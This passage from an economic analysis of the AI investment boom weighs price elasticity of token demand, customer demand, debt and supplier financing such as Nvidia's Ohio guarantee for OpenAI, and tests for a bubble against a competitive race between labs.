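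Bain's figures are not enough to calculate the elasticity of demand, because factors other than price may also have increased use. If a halved price caused all of the 5.5-fold growth in tokens, the elasticity would be about 2.5, far above the threshold of 1 at which cheaper AI raises total spending. The same method gives an absurd answer for OpenRouter in 2025, where use grew about fourteenfold while the average price per token hardly moved.

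The table divides Bain's 5.5-fold growth between lower prices and everything else, for three possible elasticities.

| Elasticity | Growth from the lower price | Growth from other causes | Effect of the lower price on spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6-fold | 3.4-fold | −19% |
| 1.0 | 2.0-fold | 2.75-fold | None |
| 1.3 | 2.5-fold | 2.2-fold | +23% |

In every row, prices halve and spending grows 2.75-fold. With an elasticity of 0.7, spending would have grown 3.4-fold if prices had stayed the same, so the price cut reduced spending. Slok's observation that prices fell while spending rose fits all three rows.

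AI use and spending also rose for many other reasons. Bain's analysts explain that companies upgraded to better models instead of keeping the savings, that agents use more tokens per request, and that teams gave AI larger tasks once they believed it could do them. More people also started using AI. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports data showing that near-daily use more than doubled. Some employers encouraged staff to use as many tokens as they could, a practice that may not last. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and later capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month.

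Better models do not seem to raise total use immediately either. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, customers on OpenRouter switched to it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost token for token. Demirer and colleagues found that major releases rarely caused a visible jump in total use, with xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 as the exception. Total use mostly grew gradually, as one would expect if companies need months to find uses for a model and build products around it.

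### What customers do when only the price changes

To isolate the effect of price, Demirer and colleagues used a feature of open models. Many companies can host the same one, and they charge different prices for it. When one host cuts its price, the model itself stays the same, so better quality can't explain an increase in its sales. The economists studied 32,539 daily observations of hosts' prices and sales in 2025. In simplified form, they estimated

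log(tokens) = β × log(price) + effects of the service + model-day effect + host-model effect.

The service effects account for speed, delay before an answer and the maximum length of text. The model-day effect removes anything that changed demand for a model at all its hosts on a given day, such as good publicity. The host-model effect removes lasting differences between hosts, such as a reputation for reliability. The regression therefore measures how a host's sales change when its price changes relative to its competitors' prices, and −β is the elasticity.

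With no adjustment for differences between models, the estimated price elasticity was 0.55. Better models attract more customers and cost more, which hides some of the response to price. Comparing hosts of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08, and the full set of adjustments raised it to 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.5.

An elasticity of 1.11 for a single host implies a much lower one for the whole market, because some of the host's extra sales come from its competitors. Suppose two hosts each sell 100 units, and one cuts its price by 10% and sells 11 more. If eight of those sales come from the other host, total sales rise by only three units, or 1.5%, while the average price falls by about 5%. The market's elasticity is then about 0.3. Demirer and colleagues therefore read their result as evidence against a Jevons effect in the short run. Two of the paper's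 four economists work at Microsoft, whose chief executive had argued the opposite, so the result is unlikely to reflect the company's interests.

The estimate could also be too low. A host may raise its price when demand is strong, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. OpenRouter's software chooses the host for some requests, partly by price, so the estimate combines the software's choices with the customers'. The estimate also relies on day-to-day price changes, so it captures little of what happens when a company redesigns its product after a year of falling prices. Demirer and colleagues do not rule out a Jevons effect over several years.

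The response to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast, cheap model that was not at the frontier, is weak evidence that cheaper AI led to more use. The model became popular on OpenRouter without immediately taking customers from other models, so it may have made new uses affordable. But customers may have switched to it from services outside OpenRouter.

A cruder comparison suggests an even weaker response to price. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, finds that a model with a 10% lower price gets only 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05–0.07. But the study compares different models without fully separating price from quality. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 cost 13 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash and was used more, presumably because many customers thought it was better.

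Nagle and Yue found that price had limited influence even when they tried to account for quality. After they adjusted for test scores and price, open models received 63–88% less use than comparable closed ones. The open model Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and programming tests at less than a tenth of the price, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more. They may have wanted to avoid the expense and effort of switching, trusted a familiar supplier or valued qualities that the tests miss. Closed labs could keep charging more after a strong free alternative appeared, which weakens the deterrence argument, at least for 2025. But the shift toward Chinese models in 2026 shows that customers' loyalty to closed models was limited.

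If the short-run elasticity is below 1, the investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 may have correctly judged how customers respond to price, but they would have underestimated how much demand would grow for other reasons.

### Customer demand as an alternative to racing

Cloud companies buy chips to serve their customers, so growing demand can raise capital spending even if the companies aren't racing. Customer demand is therefore the main alternative explanation for the boom, whether it grew because of lower prices or better products.

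The companies that entered the market fit this explanation well. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mostly because of newcomers offering open models. The number of closed-model developers on the site stayed at ten from April 2025. Open models attracted businesses that sell computing, and those businesses need chips but have no reason to hurry the next frontier model.

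Most customers used models weaker than the best available. In December 2025, 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 0.6 or less for capability, while the best model scored above 0.7. Programmers tended to choose models near the frontier, but people who wanted translation or role-play were content with much weaker ones. A company could serve much of this demand for years without training stronger models.

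Demand might even explain part of the spending on research, since customers moved to better models. But racing may also have created some of the demand. If competition led labs to release capable agents sooner, customers also used more tokens sooner, and cloud companies bought chips sooner to serve them. That spending appears in the companies' accounts as a response to customers, even though it would have come later without the race. Customer demand less easily explains why Anthropic, whose sales were growing quickly, still used most of its computing for research in the first half of 2026.

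## Debt, supplier financing and the case for a bubble

Easy financing could also explain much of the boom, even without a race. A company builds a data center before it knows what customers will pay to use it, so lenders and shareholders have to bet on future revenue. When they invest readily, companies build more, regardless of what DeepSeek or Moonshot has released. This looks much like racing because budgets rise and builders hurry in both cases.

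### Borrowing and share sales

Meta's free cash flow fell from $13.2 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to IANS's *Meta outlines $95 billion AI financing plan* (2026). On 26 October, five days after its earnings call, Meta announced plans to sell up to $95 billion of shares, about two thirds of its planned capital spending for 2026.

| Part of the plan | Amount | Terms |
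|---|---|---|
| Common shares | $22.5 billion | Buyers pay now, but Meta gets the money later |
| Convertible preferred shares | $12.5 billion | They become common shares in August 2029 |
| New Class C shares | Up to $60 billion | No votes, gradual sale from early 2027 |

Meta had not yet raised any of this money when it announced the plan, and it had not signed an agreement for the largest part. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*, reports that Meta had created the nonvoting shares only the week before. These shares would let the company raise $60 billion without weakening Zuckerberg's majority of the votes.

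Meta also builds with other companies' money. Its largest site, Hyperion in Louisiana, is a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, which has committed $7 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock to finance AI infrastructure*). Meta plans a similar partnership with the asset manager BlackRock in Texas. Such partnerships bear part of the construction cost, and Meta's own obligations may appear as leases instead of capital spending.

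Other companies are borrowing heavily too. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) puts this at about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The $305 billion equals about 42% of the four large cloud companies' planned spending on long-lived assets this year, though the Bank's estimate may include other companies.

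The Bank of England's broadest figure is slightly more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this figure includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans as well as the bonds already issued. Much of the total is therefore not debt.

Meta can no longer pay for all its construction out of profits, so it has to care more about what investors think. A free model that alarmed lenders and shareholders in 2027 could affect construction more than R1 did.

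### Suppliers that finance their customers

A chip maker can fund a lab that buys its chips. Suppose it invests $10 billion in the lab, and the lab spends the money on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker has spent a net $3 billion and owns shares it bought for $10 billion, so it comes out ahead even if those shares turn out to be worth $4 billion. This holds only if the lab would not have bought the chips without the investment. Otherwise, the chip maker has made a $10 billion investment with the usual risk.

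A supplier will back customers that an ordinary lender would refuse, which can raise spending even if the value of AI hasn't changed. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, by Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes a review of 14 such deals since 2023. Investors provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. If a lab at the center of these deals got into trouble, its suppliers would lose sales and the value of their investment at the same time.

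The largest recent case is OpenAI's campus in Pike County, Ohio. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for the campus, plus $350 billion of financing for chips. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during trading on the day the news came out. On 17 August, Nvidia signed a smaller deal, capped at $105 billion and covering about half the site.

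SB Energy will own the campus, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. If OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, several things have to happen before Nvidia pays. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, sets out the order:

1. SB Energy tries to find another tenant at the same price.
2. If it can't, it tries to sell the site.
3. Nvidia covers the remaining shortfall, up to the cap.
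4. OpenAI owes Nvidia whatever Nvidia has paid.

If Nvidia had guaranteed a value of $10 billion for one building and it sold for $7 billion, Nvidia would pay the $3 billion difference. Dina describes this as a promise about the buildings, not about OpenAI's rent, but Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* says the guarantee also includes defined portions of the lease and power payments.

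Nvidia denies that this is circular financing, arguing that OpenAI will pay the rent and that another tenant could take over the site. The argument about another tenant is persuasive if OpenAI fails for reasons of its own, but much weaker if the whole industry is in trouble. Other labs would then be giving up data centers too, and the resale price would fall just when Nvidia had to make up the difference.

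Nvidia also concedes that frontier labs are growing faster than their credit can support and often can't secure such sites alone. The guarantee therefore allows some construction that lenders would otherwise have refused to finance or charged more for. Nvidia has good reason to offer it, because one generation of chips for the first half of the site could bring in $150–200 billion, more than its maximum loss under the guarantee.

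Investors limited Nvidia's role. An analyst at the research firm Omdia, quoted in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026), thought the risk to Nvidia's finances had made them very nervous. Outside lenders may take over some of that risk. A week before the OpenAI deal, Nvidia and six financial institutions launched platforms meant to attract more than $500 billion of outside money to AI infrastructure. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) adds that US regulators had made this easier in July, when their staff concluded that the sponsors of certain data center debt need not keep a share of the risk.

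Guarantees can't explain the boom so far. Before the Ohio deal, all of Nvidia's guarantees for its partners' leases came to at most $3.5 billion, according to The State of AI. The Ohio guarantee takes effect in stages between 2028 and 2030. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that the limit on Nvidia's guarantees had reached $118 billion by 25 October 2026, but the company had not had to pay anything. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, estimates that the main frontier labs will account for about 15% of the company's data center revenue in 2026, according to the same outlet. Even if suppliers had paid for all those chips, most of Nvidia's sales would have come from elsewhere. However, cloud companies also buy chips to rent to labs, so the labs' share of demand may be higher than 15%.

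Grogan makes a stronger claim, that circular financing produced the labs' high valuations and high training costs. An ordinary investor presses a company to save money, but Amazon, which invested $8 billion in Anthropic, also sells it computing and so gains when Anthropic spends more. By February 2026 Amazon valued its stake at $60.6 billion, using its own models. Grogan is right about the incentives, which could make research budgets grow without pressure from a rival. But Grogan expected the structure to collapse, and in November public investors with nothing to sell to Anthropic valued the company at about four times its February price.

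### Faster tax deductions

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, also made US tax law more generous by letting companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the first year. The deduction covers equipment acquired after 19 January 2025, the day before DeepSeek released R1. Any difference in American spending before and after R1 may therefore partly reflect the tax change.

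Letting companies deduct the cost of a server immediately has only a small effect on what it costs them. Suppose a company buys $100 of servers and pays 21% tax on its profits. Deducting the cost evenly over five years saves $4.20 a year, or $21 in total, while deducting it at once saves the full $21 immediately. At an interest rate of 8%, having the money sooner is worth about $2.90. The old rules already allowed companies to deduct 40% of the cost immediately in 2025, which reduces the gain to about $1.70.

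The tax change amounts to a discount of 2–3% on servers, which can't explain budgets that nearly doubled in a year. It has a larger effect on cash flow, because a company pays about $10 less tax in the first year for each $100 of servers and can spend that money on more machines. Companies also couldn't count on the tax change when they announced their plans in January and February 2025.

### When a data center pays for itself

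*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026), a paper by Qianan Wang and Zen Chen, gives a simple condition for AI infrastructure to pay its way:

AI revenue ≥ capital spending / *L* + running costs + *r* × *K*,

where *L* is the number of years the equipment stays useful, *K* is the capital invested and *r* is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require.

This example assumes that a site with 1 GW of computing costs $50 billion, the low end of Nvidia's estimate, and that running it costs $4 billion a year.

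| Useful life | Required return | Spending / *L* | Running costs | *r* × *K* | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8% | $10.0 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion | $18.0 billion |
| 3 years | 8% | $16.7 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion | $24.7 billion |
| 5 years | 12% | $10.0 billion | $4 billion | $6 billion | $20.0 billion |
| 5 years | 4% | $10.0 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion | $16.0 billion |

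The result depends most on how long the chips stay useful, and people in the industry disagree about that. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that six-year-old chips still run at full pace, according to Fortune (2025). But customers may not pay enough for older chips that still work once newer ones do the same job for much less.

The condition also shows how cheap financing could hide the effect of an open model. Suppose a company expects $18.5 billion a year from the site, and a free rival model then cuts this to $17 billion. The company cancels the site if investors require a return of 8%, but still builds it if they require 4%. An observer who saw the new data center might conclude that the release had deterred nobody, although it had cost the company $1.5 billion a year.

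The formula works best for a single site. If a company buys $50 billion of equipment every year and each batch lasts five years, it will eventually have five batches wearing out at once. It then has to recover $50 billion a year, but applying the formula to a single year's spending gives only $10 billion.

The four large cloud companies plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. If the assets last five years and the required return is 8%, recovering that one year's spending would take about $204 billion a year in revenue, not counting running costs. Some of the money pays for buildings that last much longer or for things unrelated to AI, so the revenue needed from AI is lower.

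OpenAI and Anthropic don't spend enough to cover the cloud companies' AI capital spending. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's 2026 computing budget at about $50 billion, and Anthropic spent at a yearly rate of $39 billion in the third quarter. Some of that combined $89 billion goes to other suppliers. The cloud companies have to earn the rest from other customers, advertising and their own products. OpenAI's computing budget also exceeds its annualized third-quarter revenue of $40 billion, so outside investors pay for some of its computing.

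### Tests for a bubble

Economists use "bubble" to mean the part of a price that expected future profits can't justify, which is narrower than the casual sense of any price that has risen a lot. Investors may knowingly pay that extra part if they expect to resell at a higher price.

This has a consequence that some tests exploit. Suppose investors want a 10% return, and the bubble has a 20% chance of bursting each year and leaving nothing. If it survives, it has to grow by

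1.10 / 0.80 − 1 = 37.5%

a year to make up for the risk. A bubble that investors expect to burst has to grow faster and faster than ordinary profits would warrant.

Wang and Chen propose examining five kinds of evidence: how much a company depends on AI, whether its profits justify its price, how the price has moved, how much hype and new share issuance surround it, and whether its capital spending can pay off. They recommend assessing chips, cloud services, data centers, AI models and applications separately, because one can be overpriced while another is not.

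Two of the tests look only at how a price moves. The first relates each change in the price to its previous level:

change in *y* = α + β × previous *y* + effects of recent changes + noise.

If β is above zero, the price rises faster the higher it gets. Repeating the calculation over many different periods shows when such an episode began and ended. The second test fits the curve

log *p*(*t*) = *A* + *B*(*t*ᶜ − *t*)^*m* + *C*(*t*ᶜ − *t*)^*m* × cos(ω log(*t*ᶜ − *t*) − φ).

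In a typical bubble, the curve's first term steepens as the critical date *t*ᶜ approaches, and the cosine adds swings that come closer together. The curve has so many adjustable numbers that it can also fit prices that were never in a bubble.

Neither test can distinguish a bubble from explosive growth in a business's profits. Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold between March 2025 and November 2026, but its ratio of valuation to revenue fell by half. Wang and Chen therefore suggest running the tests on such ratios as well as on prices.

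The paper concludes that AI is a "real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". It places the greatest risk in privately held model developers, low-margin applications and speculative data center projects, and the least in the leading infrastructure suppliers, which have large revenues and high margins. This conclusion is sensible but rests on judgment, because the paper designs tests and reviews other people's evidence but doesn't run any tests. It also dates from May 2026, before Nvidia's Ohio guarantee and Anthropic's listing.

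Greenwood and colleagues found that, across many industries, sharp rises in share prices made a crash more likely but did not lower average returns. Investors who keep funding data centers despite talk of a bubble may therefore be taking a reasonable gamble.

### The case against a bubble

The writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. In the dot-com boom, by contrast, investors paid high prices for many companies with little revenue and no clear way to earn more.

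New capacity has also filled quickly, as Azure's accelerating growth suggests. In the late 1990s, by contrast, telecom companies laid far more fiber than customers needed, much of it with borrowed money. An empty data center would be strong evidence of overbuilding, but so far capacity has been short.

However, shortages can make demand look stronger than it is. Customers who fear they won't get enough chips may order the same capacity from two suppliers, then cancel the extra orders once supply catches up. Some demand comes from labs that pay with investors' money. If funding stopped, those labs would cancel orders, and capacity that looks scarce today could become plentiful. Revenue from people who use AI at work or at home is more reliable evidence of demand, because those customers don't depend on funding rounds.

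The IMF's October report notes that the companies at the core of the AI industry have been profitable so far, which has eased the pressure on share valuations, according to 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026). But the IMF warns that weaker investment or profits could trigger a fall in prices, which debt and circular deals would then make worse. It recommends limits on borrowing in AI, according to *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026).

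In October the IMF considered financial conditions fairly loose. Six weeks later the Bank of England described rising borrowing costs worldwide and a sharp fall in share prices caused by doubts about AI companies. 信報's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026) reports that the Bank still considered valuations high on some measures and found AI financing complex, circular and opaque. Both institutions look for threats to the financial system, so their warnings are not forecasts that AI spending will fall.

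### Telling a bubble from a race

Racing can lead companies to overbuild, and the money available in a bubble can fund the race. Wang and Chen describe some cloud spending as defensive, meaning that a company builds because it might otherwise lose customers or partners, even when it expects a poor return. The data centers may then lose money even if no investor overestimated their profits. In the Ohio deal, OpenAI said it wanted the capacity to meet demand and "maintain our lead as the frontier AI research laboratory". A supplier that hopes to sell chips is helping to finance a lab that hopes to stay ahead, so the campus fits both the racing and the bubble explanations.

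They should part ways when circumstances change.

| Event | If cheap money drives spending | If a race drives spending | If customers drive spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders demand higher returns | Builders that rely on debt stop first | Labs and their backers accept worse terms to keep building | Sites with paying customers continue |
| A lab's computing budget shrinks | Research and customer service shrink together | The lab protects research | The lab protects customer service |
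| A rival releases a stronger model | Little change unless investors react | The lab orders more or starts training sooner | Change follows if customers leave |
| New capacity stands idle | Building continues while funding lasts | Labs fill it with research | Building slows |

The most visible of these signs is who keeps building when credit tightens, but that may reflect a company's finances rather than its view of rivals. Alphabet is rich enough to continue when a small data center company might have to stop. The sign in the second row is less ambiguous, because a lab that made paying customers wait so that it could train its next model would be giving up income for speed.

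Recent events offer partial evidence. Meta ran out of spare cash and sold shares instead of cutting its budget. That suggests determination, but also that selling shares was attractive, since high prices let a company raise more money per share. OpenAI's priorities will be clearer from how it divides its computing after its disappointing autumn funding round than from the size of its lease in Ohio. Anthropic delayed its next training run in the same month as its record share sale, so plentiful money did not make it hurry on that occasion.

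A bust might not end the race. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that the strongest companies could absorb their rivals, as happened with railroads. In Gan's model, having fewer labs would slow the race. But the survivors, and anyone who wanted to run an open model, could buy or rent unused data centers cheaply.
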